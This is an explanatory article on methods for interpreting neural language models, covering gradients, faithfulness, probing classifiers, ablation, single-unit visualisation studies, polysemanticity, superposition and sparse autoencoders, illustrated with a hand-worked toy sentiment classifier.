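# Visualisation, rationales and adversarial examples as ways to explain neural language models and find their weaknesses

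## What it means to explain a language model or find its weaknesses

A neural language model is a computer program that takes in text and returns a prediction, such as the next word of a sentence or a label for a film review. It computes the prediction using a very large set of stored numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers by repeatedly running the model on example text and adjusting each number slightly to make the predictions less wrong. A model built this way can work very well even when its makers can't say why it gave one answer and not another.

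Earlier language software was easier to interpret, at least in principle, because its builders chose the features it used, such as parts of speech or grammatical roles, and could look up how much each one counted. Researchers who study neural models must instead examine the numbers inside the network, work out which words of the input mattered, have the model give a reason for its answer, or search for inputs on which it fails. These methods produce different kinds of evidence, and much of the dispute in the field is about what conclusions a given result supports.

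### How text becomes an output

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model narrowly, as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In its example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

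The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word is often a single token, but words in other languages are usually split more. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and becomes 27 tokens. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning inside the network. After training, tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so "sweet" is closer to "honey" than to "soup".

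The embeddings feed into layers of units. A unit, or neuron, is one number that the network computes, and its value on a given input is its activation. To compute it, the network takes a weighted sum of the unit's inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a non-linear function to the result (Zettlemoyer, *NN review and Neural LMs*, lecture slides). One common choice of function is max(0, x), which turns every negative number into zero. Without a non-linear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and a word would add the same amount to the score whatever words were beside it. The multipliers in these sums are called weights, and the weights and biases together are the network's parameters, the numbers it stores. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

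The last layer produces a score for each possible output. To turn these scores into probabilities, the model raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If there are only two labels, and the first always scores 0 while the second scores z, the second label's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Almost every method also uses the gradient of an output with respect to an input, which is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes and everything else stays fixed. If raising an input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, the gradient is 2. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes why gradients are used for explanation. If a small change in an input causes a big change in the output, that input is important. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so researchers usually take gradients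 with respect to the numbers in a word's embedding, which can vary smoothly.

### A model small enough to work by hand

With billions of parameters it is hard to check whether an explanation is right. The following classifier, which sorts film reviews into positive and negative, is small enough that anyone can. It has four words and one unit:

z = 2·great + 1·Oscar − 2·bad − 1·not + 4·h, with h = max(0, not + bad − 1)

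Each word counts 1 if the review contains it and 0 otherwise. All other words count 0. The label is positive if z is above 0, and the probability of the positive label is P(positive) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weights were not learned through training and are useful only because a reader can see all of them.

The review "not bad" contains both words, so h = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1. The score is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1, which gives a probability of about 0.73 and the label positive. The label is positive because of the unit h, which is zero unless "not" and "bad" occur together. When they do, it adds 4 to the score, which outweighs the −3 from the two words.

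| Review | h | z | P(positive) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | positive |
| bad | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | negative |
| not bad | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | positive |
| not great | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | positive |

The gradient of z with respect to "great" is 2 in every review, but the gradient with respect to "bad" depends on which words the review contains. In a review with neither "bad" nor "not", h stays at zero under any small change, so the gradient is −2, the word's own weight. In "not bad", h is active, and the gradient is −2 + 4 = 2. A gradient therefore describes the model at one input, and can have the opposite sign at another. We try each method below on this toy classifier.

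### Why this output, and where it goes wrong

We can explain completely why the classifier labels "not bad" positive. The two words subtract 3 points from the review's score, the pair adds 4, and the total of 1 is above 0. But this explanation doesn't reveal the error in the last row of the table, where the classifier labels "not great" positive even though it is a complaint. That happens because "great" adds 2, "not" subtracts only 1, and no unit detects that pair.

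A tester who tries "not great" finds a real fault but doesn't learn its cause, which matters for the repair. If the tester guesses that "not" has too little weight and changes it from −1 to −3, "not great" correctly comes out negative, with a score of −1. But "not bad", which the model used to get right, now comes out negative too.

In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, a survey of the field, Belinkov and Glass (2018) write that "understanding a model requires also an understanding of its failures". That seems right, but explaining a model and finding its weaknesses still need separate work, because researchers can explain a correct answer without finding any of the model's faults, or list many faults without learning how the model works.

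The question of why can also be divided into more specific questions. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, illustrate this with a made-up example in which a sentiment classifier reads the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". The correct label is negative, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.18. One could ask which tokens counted most, which training examples influenced the prediction, what the model would treat as an opposite example, or how the prediction could be explained in writing. The answers are usually called local explanations because they concern a single prediction. A global explanation describes the whole model, for example how it relates words to each other or which general rules summarise some part of its behaviour.

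The toy classifier's formula is a perfect global explanation of it. Madsen and colleagues point out that printing all the weights of a model would also count as a global explanation, arguably at the lowest possible level of abstraction, but nobody could read the printout for a model with 405 billion parameters. A useful explanation of such a model has to leave things out. In their view, more abstract explanations tend to be easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less accurately.

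### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation that leaves things out can sound right and still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which earlier work had often treated as the same property. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

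An explanation can sound plausible to any English speaker and still be false of the model. Somebody might explain this model's verdict on "not bad" by saying that "not" reverses the meaning of the word after it, but the model has no such rule and does not even register the order of words. Its verdict on "not great" shows that the explanation is false, though a person who had seen only the "not bad" review would have no reason to doubt it.

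In Jacovi and Goldberg's higher-stakes example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible case, worse than having none, because it encourages unfounded confidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that people do better at a task when they have explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would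 improve. The system would be useful, but it would not explain the model, because the highlights would be unrelated to what the model had used.

Researchers have built tests that do not rely on human opinion, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind these tests. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg present these as the field's working assumptions, without claiming that they are true.

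The toy classifier violates at least two of them. Its four words allow only sixteen different inputs, so a table of sixteen stored answers would make the same prediction on every review by a different process, without adding anything up. The words "not" and "bad" also do not contribute independently, because the unit h makes them interact.

An explanation simplifies the computation, so there will always be some input on which the two differ, and a critic who looks hard enough will find it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all. For the toy classifier, describing faithfulness by region is much more informative than a verdict of "unfaithful", because "add up the weights of the words" is exact on the twelve inputs that do not contain both "not" and "bad", and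 wrong by 4 points on the other four.

Some researchers have long hoped to avoid the problem by building models whose design is itself the explanation. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a field with two camps, one that trusts only such models and one that explains ordinary models after training (post hoc). Jacovi and Goldberg reply to the first camp that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs the same testing as any other.

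### Access and evidence

How much anyone can find out about a language model depends first on their access to it. White-box access means access to the model's weights, and therefore to its activations and gradients. Black-box access means being able to send in text and see the output. In practice, the kind of access often depends on whether the model is proprietary. Makers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to run, whereas makers of proprietary models offer access only through a website or a programming interface, as Jurafsky and Martin note.

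Access to a model comes in degrees. In their 2021 survey, Madsen and colleagues rank explanation methods by whether they need only the ability to run the model or also the training data, the gradients, the embeddings, or everything. Even black-box attacks differ in the access they need. Some that Belinkov and Glass class as black-box don't use the weights but do need the probability the model assigns to its answer, so they would fail against a service that returns only the answer.

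With black-box access to the toy classifier, one could try all sixteen inputs and know its behaviour completely, but still be unable to tell it from the table of stored answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, argues more generally that several distinct explanations can account equally well for the same pattern of inputs and outputs. It adds that the ambiguity remains when people look inside the model, because of the kind of evidence they collect there.

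Most of this work is correlational. Researchers record a network's activations on many texts and look for a match with some property of those texts. The most common method is to train a small classifier to predict a property such as tense or part of speech from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. Belinkov and Glass cite a machine translation study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues in which such a classifier recovered the tense correctly about 90% of the time from the network's encoding of the sentence, but the translations had the right tense only 79% of the time.

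We can reproduce the gap in the toy classifier by adding a second unit that equals 1 whenever the word "director" appears and connecting it to the score with a weight of 0. The unit's activation tracks the word perfectly, but no output depends on it.

An intervention directly tests whether a model uses a piece of information, by changing something inside the model or in its input and checking whether the output changes. Switching off a unit is called ablation. Setting h to zero while the classifier reads "not bad" lowers the score from 1 to −3 and the probability from 0.73 to about 0.05. Setting the "director" unit to zero changes neither. Belinkov and Glass cite an example in a real network by Giulianelli and colleagues, who predicted from a recurrent network's activations whether a verb should be singular or plural, then adjusted an activation wherever that prediction was wrong. The network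 handled agreement better through the rest of the sentence, which is good evidence that the information had an effect. They did not report how the adjustment affected the model's overall quality.

A correlation may reflect information that the network doesn't use or, worse, appear in a network that has learned nothing. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a well-known transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models), with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was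 positive, and a small classifier trained on the activations reached a non-trivial accuracy. Correcting for the number of correlations tried should remove the first result, as the paper acknowledges. The classifier's accuracy is harder to dismiss, and the obvious safeguard is to run every analysis on a randomised copy of the network too and see how much of the finding remains.

Interventions can miss components that matter, because large networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. If a researcher switches one off and another compensates, the output stays the same and the researcher can wrongly conclude that the first did nothing. Ablating a unit is therefore more informative when the output changes, and even then only about that unit's role on that input.

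### Elman's networks and the survey of 2018

These worries are about as old as the methods. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), the psycholinguist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in 10,000 artificial sentences of two or three words. A recurrent network reads a sequence word by word and feeds its own previous activations back in as a memory. Elman's had 150 units between input and output. He coded each of the 29 words in the vocabulary as a string of zeros with a single 1, so nothing in the code marked a word as a noun or a verb.

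After training the network, Elman averaged the activations that each word produced over all its occurrences and grouped the averages by similarity. The words fell into nouns and verbs. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate ones into humans and animals. Elman then replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", throughout a new set of sentences and ran them through the network without further training. "Zog" appeared in the same position in the grouping as "man" had.

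According to a footnote, Tony Plate had pointed out to Elman that words of one category occur in similar contexts, and that these contexts affect the activations. Averaging over contexts could therefore produce neat categories even in a network that had learned nothing. The dead salmon study illustrated a similar problem 19 years later. Elman advised checking the result by grouping single occurrences instead of averages. The same doubt seems to apply to the "zog" result, because "zog" appeared in exactly the contexts that "man" would have had.

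The next year, *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) followed a network's activations through a sentence one word at a time. The network had 70 hidden units and had learned sentences with relative clauses. Elman plotted its state along principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, each a mixture of all the units. Along the second component, the states for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" separated at the first word, stayed apart through the relative clause, and came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer matters. Elman warned that the directions of interest need not line up with single units. Elman also noted that such networks encode distinctions the task does not call for, so finding a distinction in the activations does not show that the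 network uses it.

In their survey, Belinkov and Glass divided work of this kind into studies of what linguistic information networks capture, visualisation, challenge sets (test collections built around particular phenomena), adversarial examples (inputs altered so that the model errs), and explanations of predictions. They found that researchers had seldom evaluated visualisations beyond showing a few telling examples, and that only a handful of studies had asked people to judge them. They also called explaining individual predictions "a relatively under-explored area", in which methods that point to parts of the input revealed little about the model's internal computation.

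The second verdict is now out of date. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) divides its survey of current explanation methods by the three main types of transformer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shift from analyses that suit any model towards ones made for transformers, including interventions. The complaint about evaluation seems less dated, judging by the random BERT. The August 2026 release of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook contains about half a chapter on interpretability, with the rest still to come.

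## Seeing what a single unit responds to

Elman mostly studied his units in groups, through averages and principal components. A more direct approach is to pick one unit and watch it while the model processes text. Researchers hope its behaviour will be simple enough to describe in a few words, such as "on inside quotation marks".

### From a picture to a role

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Run a body of text (a corpus) through the model and record one unit's activation at every word or character.
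2. Colour the text by activation, for example blue where it is high and red where it is low. The result is an activation heat map.
3. Sort the corpus by activation and collect the passages on which the unit is most active, its top-activating examples.
4. Guess what these passages have in common.
5. Test the guess on new text, including text on which the unit ought to stay off.
6. Ablate the unit and check whether the output changes as the guess predicts.

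The first four steps take little work, but stopping there is risky because their results can make a wrong explanation look convincing, as the toy classifier shows. Suppose someone inspects the unit h on the reviews "not bad", "not bad at all", "bad", "great" and "Oscar". It is 1 on the two reviews that contain "not" and 0 on the rest, so they would naturally guess that h is a negation unit. Ablation seems to confirm this. Setting h to zero flips "not bad" from positive to negative, as expected if the classifier had lost its negation unit, and the last three reviews keep their labels.

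But h is 0 on "not great", and it is 1 on "bad, and not even short", where "bad" is not negated. The unit detects only whether "not" and "bad" occur in the same review. Ablation could not show that the name was wrong, because it tested only whether h matters for "not bad", which it does. The wrong name also hides a fault in the model, which gives "bad, and not even short" a score of 1 and labels it positive. This would surprise anyone who believed that h was a negation unit.

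### Cells that track quotes and lines

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) looked for units with nameable functions in networks that predict text one character at a time. They trained some networks on Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of nearly plain English, and others on the source code of the Linux kernel, about 6.2 million characters full of brackets and indentation. They mostly analysed the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network designed to hold information for longer than Elman's network could.

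An LSTM has memory cells, units whose values carry over from one character to the next. At each character the network updates a cell's value c by the rule

new c = f × old c + i × g

where g is a candidate value between −1 and 1, and f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 called gates. The forget gate f sets how much of the old value survives, and the input gate i sets how much of the new one enters. With f at 1 and i at 0, the cell keeps its value unchanged. A third gate, the output gate, controls how much of the cell's value reaches the rest of the network.

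Karpathy and colleagues coloured the text by each cell's value and found several cells with roles a reader can name. One cell's value started high at the beginning of each line and fell with every character until the line ended, so it tracked the position in the line. Another cell was on inside quotation marks. In the networks trained on Linux source code, some cells were on inside comments or inside the parentheses after an "if", and one grew stronger as the indentation deepened.

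In one example the quote cell stayed on for about 230 characters, which is surprising because the training gradients reached back only 100. Training therefore could not directly reward the network for keeping track of an opening quotation mark any longer than that. Karpathy and colleagues suppose that the cell first developed on shorter quotations and then generalised. This seems plausible, since the rule "stay on until the closing mark" does not depend on length.

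Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was below 0.1 (left-saturated) or above 0.9 (right-saturated). Several forget gates were almost always above 0.9, and the paper describes their cells as nearly perfect integrators, which accumulate input and lose almost none of it. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so no cell discarded its past at every step. Gates in the first layer were seldom saturated in either direction, and they could not explain why.

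A cut-off of 0.9 is a loose standard for memory, though. If a forget gate stays at 0.9 and nothing refreshes the cell, about a third of the cell's value is left after ten characters (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). To keep half of it over 230 characters, the gate would have to stay at about 0.997. The saturation figures therefore identify cells that may store long-term memory, but do not show that they do.

Better evidence came from comparing the LSTM with a model that predicts from counts of character sequences and can look back only 20 characters. The LSTM had the lower loss (a measure of error that falls as the model gives the correct next character a higher probability), at 1.082 against 1.195 on *War and Peace* and 0.840 against 0.889 on Linux. It did much better on line breaks, which come about every 70 characters in the novel. On closing braces in the code, it was only slightly better when the opening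 brace was within 20 characters. Beyond that, its lead was large up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. So the network as a whole does use distant text, but Karpathy and colleagues did not test by ablation whether it does so through the cells in the pictures.

### Searching through many units

A person can't realistically read heat maps for thousands of units. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, an interactive tool that starts from a phrase instead of a unit. The user selects a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool finds the units whose activations stay above it throughout the phrase. It then searches the corpus for other passages in which many of the same units are active, and lists the 50 best matches beside annotations such as parts of speech.

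In a network trained on newspaper text, selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases. Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool cannot confirm or deny hypotheses, so they tested separately whether the network distinguishes noun phrases from verb phrases. They compared the sets of active units for all the noun and verb phrases in an annotated corpus and found that the two kinds did separate. They also found that single units in text models rarely had a clear meaning, apart from those that responded to quotes, brackets and commas. Karpathy's examples may therefore be more typical of punctuation and layout than of language in general.

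*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced RNNVis a year later, a tool that describes units by the words they respond to. For each word, it averages the change in a unit's value over all occurrences of that word, then groups related units and words. Ming and colleagues found that a typical word changed almost every unit and that a unit could respond strongly to a whole set of words. Their groups included one of prepositions and one of modal verbs such as "would" and "could". Tony Plate's objection to Elman applies here too, since these groups also come from averages over contexts.

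The tool did help find a fault in one network's training data. An expert (one of the paper's co-authors) was examining a 50-unit network that sorted restaurant reviews, and noticed that "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display of negative words. The training data contained about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the team balanced the data and retrained the network, test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.

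Plotting a unit's activations can leave its role unclear, even in a small network. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained a network with only 15 units to solve nested sums such as "(ten minus (five plus three))" and plotted every unit. Two units changed sharply whenever the calculation switched from adding to subtracting, so an observer would describe them the same way. But the output weights showed that one lowered the predicted answer while the other hardly affected it. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that such plots give useful pointers but few firm or quantitative results, and that they miss information spread over several units. They turned to small classifiers trained on all the activations together, though these can detect information the network does not use.

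### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found what became the best-known single unit in a language model. They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units for about a month on 82 million Amazon reviews. It was trained only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character), with no labels for which reviews were favourable. They then ran labelled reviews through it, recorded the final value of every unit, and trained a simple classifier on these values. One unit had a much larger weight in the classifier than the others.

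On IMDB film reviews, the unit's final values formed two separate peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on this number classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that almost all the sentiment information the model retained was in this one unit. Their heat maps show its value rising and falling as a review moves between praise and complaint. They took the six reviews shown from a set of 100 with high contrast, so the heat maps show the unit at its clearest.

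They also held the unit at a fixed value while the model generated text. At 1, the model wrote reviews like "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints such as "A waste of time and money", though some of the negative samples still contained positive sentences. These samples suggest that the unit affects what the model writes, but they don't show how reliably it does so.

The conclusion about where the information is stored is weaker. The 0.58-point difference shows that the other 4,095 units add little once a classifier has the sentiment unit, but they could still contain much the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training classifiers on the original network with and without the unit. They used their own split of the data, so their IMDB figures differ slightly from the original.

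| Test accuracy (%) | All units | Sentiment unit removed | Sentiment unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

A classifier can do without the sentiment unit. Removing it never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points, and on the first dataset accuracy rose very slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on that dataset, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most were more accurate than a classifier using only the sentiment unit. But they each used 100 units rather than one, so the sentiment unit is still a remarkably compact summary.

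However, they removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs and left the language model intact. The other units may have received some of their sentiment information from the sentiment unit at earlier steps. So the experiment doesn't show what the model would do without the unit, and it doesn't contradict the intervention by Radford and colleagues.

In another of their tests, adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank cut the accuracy of the all-units classifier from 91.76% to 52.17%. One extra word made little difference to the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten brought accuracy down to about 50%. The network's final state evidently depends heavily on the last few words, so "sentiment of the recent text" would probably be a more accurate name for what the unit tracks. Radford and colleagues described it as an estimate of local sentiment.

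### Switching units off in a running model

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, ablated units in the language model itself. The model had 1,300 units in two layers and was trained to predict words in Wikipedia text. They measured how often it gave the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the wrong one in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets", where a plural noun separates the singular subject from its verb. Then they set each unit to zero, one at a time, and repeated the test.

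Two units stood out. Turning off unit 776 lowered accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" from 92.0% to 48.0%, about what guessing would give. Turning off unit 988 lowered accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" from 87.2% to 54.2%. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones, so Lakretz and colleagues called them the plural and singular units.

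In simple sentences like "the boy greets the guy", ablating any single unit did little harm to accuracy. Other units also carry the subject's number, but they switch to the number of the most recent noun, which works when no other noun comes between the subject and the verb. Ablating ten of these short-range units together reduced accuracy on simple sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten. A researcher who had tested only simple sentences, ablating one unit at a time, would have concluded that no unit mattered for agreement.

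The effect of ablating a unit also depended on the test sentences. On a collection of natural sentences, ablating the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but ablating the singular unit had no comparable effect. The singular unit's role became visible only in sentences the researchers had constructed for the experiment.

Lakretz and colleagues then looked for what controls the two units and found a third, unit 1150, whose activation was high from the subject to the main verb and then dropped, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between. Its exceptionally strong connections to the number units pushed their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which makes an LSTM cell hold its value. The activations, ablations and weights all support the same account, which is much better evidence than a heat map alone. When the network chose the wrong verb, the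 number units still nearly always held the right number, so knowing what a unit represents is not enough to predict the output. Interference from the short-range units may have caused these errors.

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) ranked units by importance before examining what each unit did. They reasoned that separately trained models should learn similar important units, so they ranked each unit by how well it correlated with units in other models. In an English–Spanish model, setting the top 50 of 500 units to zero lowered BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones, by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 to 3 points for the bottom 50.

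The heat maps of Bau and colleagues include the exceptions to a unit's usual pattern. A tense unit in the English–Arabic model was positive on "recognizes" and "recalls" and negative on "published" and "held". Because "held" has no "-ed" ending, the unit cannot be responding to that ending alone. But it was also weakly positive on the nouns "videos" and "punishments", presumably because they end in "s" like present-tense verbs. Another unit responded to numbers only when they opened a sentence, as in a numbered list. Bau and colleagues say it would be hard to think of testing for such behaviour in advance, which is a good reason to look at units before forming hypotheses.

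Bau and colleagues also changed activations to control the translation. Altering one tense unit in the English–Spanish model turned past-tense verbs into present-tense ones 67% of the time and did the reverse 49% of the time. The best success rates for changing grammatical number and gender were 37% and 21%, using five units each. They suspect that these properties are spread over more units.

### When the meaning changes with the corpus

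Top-activating examples depend on the corpus as well as on the unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined unit 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top examples described events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, they described characters handling objects, such as pulling a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each corpus by itself would have suggested a clear but different role for the unit, even though the model was the same.

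To see how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences from four corpora without saying how they had chosen each set. Two annotators looked at each set for a shared pattern. Both found one in 80% of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a unit, compared with 14% of random sets. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora.

They ran the same test on random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of the layer's 768 units. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction. If arbitrary mixtures look as meaningful as units do, a pattern in a unit's top examples is very weak evidence that the model uses the unit to represent it.

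Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, BERT's activations place similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and therefore resemble each other. Second, different corpora occupy different regions of this space, so each has its own group of sentences furthest along a given direction. Third, people are prone to see patterns; one annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per set on average and another 1.6.

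Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that some units track something that holds across different kinds of text. They divided the sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often each common word appeared in each band. In any one corpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of the pairs of a unit and a word, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora, but that is still far more than chance would produce. Lists of top examples are a poor way to find these patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several corpora, advice that also applies to the person who saw h only on "not bad" and its variants.

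Researchers have since disagreed about whether interventions can mislead in a similar way. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that altering activations along chosen directions can create interpretability illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that the definition of an illusion used by Makelov and colleagues would include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the practical cases to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method.

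For sentiment, at least, work on large language models suggests that a direction in the activations is a better object of study than a single unit. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction captures most of the positive–negative distinction across a range of models, and that intervening on it affects their outputs. Researchers still disagree about whether single units are the right pieces to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that single units describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders (second networks trained to re-express the activations), while *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) finds such features easier to interpret.

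## Whether one unit has one meaning

The most famous unit with two meanings is in the image model InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and such units are common in language models too. By 2023 much of the field had stopped trying to explain models one unit at a time and was training second networks to find better pieces to explain. In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on units too early.

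In a transformer, the units in dispute are those in the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each block updates. Attention blocks add information from other tokens, while MLP blocks process each token separately and add the result. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an MLP unit adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector. The text determines only the size and sign of the activation, so the unit always changes the stream along the same line.

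### The case against single units

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many units respond to unrelated inputs.
2. A network represents more concepts than it has units, so it can't give each concept its own.
3. It must therefore spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts.
4. A single unit is then the wrong thing to look at, because it holds fragments of many concepts and the whole of none.

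Researchers call this sharing of units superposition. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives it as one likely reason why units are polysemantic.

A model can store more concepts than it has units without mixing them up. For example, suppose a model of film reviews has two units, A and B, and must record which of three topics a review discusses.

| Topic | Unit A | Unit B |
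|---|---|---|
| acting | 1 | 0 |
| music | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| plot | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a topic, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that topic's numbers and adds the results. For a review about music, this gives 1 for music and −0.5 for each of the other topics. If the layer then replaces negative numbers with zero, only music is left. But a review about both acting and music gives only 0.5 for each, and a review about all three topics leaves both units at 0, the same as a review that discusses none of them.

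So superposition works well when few concepts are present at once and poorly otherwise. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example with five concepts in two units, where "dog" and "heart" together could look like "apple". It also describes a very small model that Anthropic's interpretability team trained to represent 400 features with 30 units.

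### Describing units automatically

If units have short, accurate descriptions, a program should be able to find them. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), using GPT-4 to describe the units of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a description of each unit from passages marked with the unit's activations. Then, given only that description and other text, it predicted the unit's activation at each token. The unit's score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

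We can score the wrong description from the previous section, "h is a negation unit", in the same way. On the reviews "not bad", "bad" and "great", a simulator that follows the description predicts 1, 0 and 0. These match the true values, so the correlation is 1. Adding "not great", where the prediction is 1 but the true value is 0, lowers the correlation to 0.58. So the score depends on the texts as well as the description.

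Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that it found only about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure. In a study Anthropic published the same year, a person rated the units of a one-layer language model out of 14. The median unit got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

Jing Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's descriptions of units. They took each description to mean that the unit fires on all the texts the description covers and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates by this standard. When the researchers intervened on the units, they found little or no evidence that the units had the causal role described.

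A bad description can mean that the unit has no simple role or that the describer did a poor job. In 2023, most researchers favoured the first explanation, as the superposition argument would suggest. Describers have improved since then. Arora and colleagues use descriptions by Choi and colleagues (2024), who had a language model write 20 candidates for each unit and kept the one that best helped a specially trained simulator predict the unit's activations.

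### Sparse autoencoders

If each concept is a direction in the activations, as in the table of topics, then one could try to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the model's activations x into a longer list of features f, and a decoder turns the features back into an estimate x̂ of the activations:

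f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x has n numbers and f has m, with m much larger than n. W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are constants, and σ is a non-linear function such as max(0, x). Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to minimise the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the absolute feature values, so it favours solutions with few active features. The constant λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

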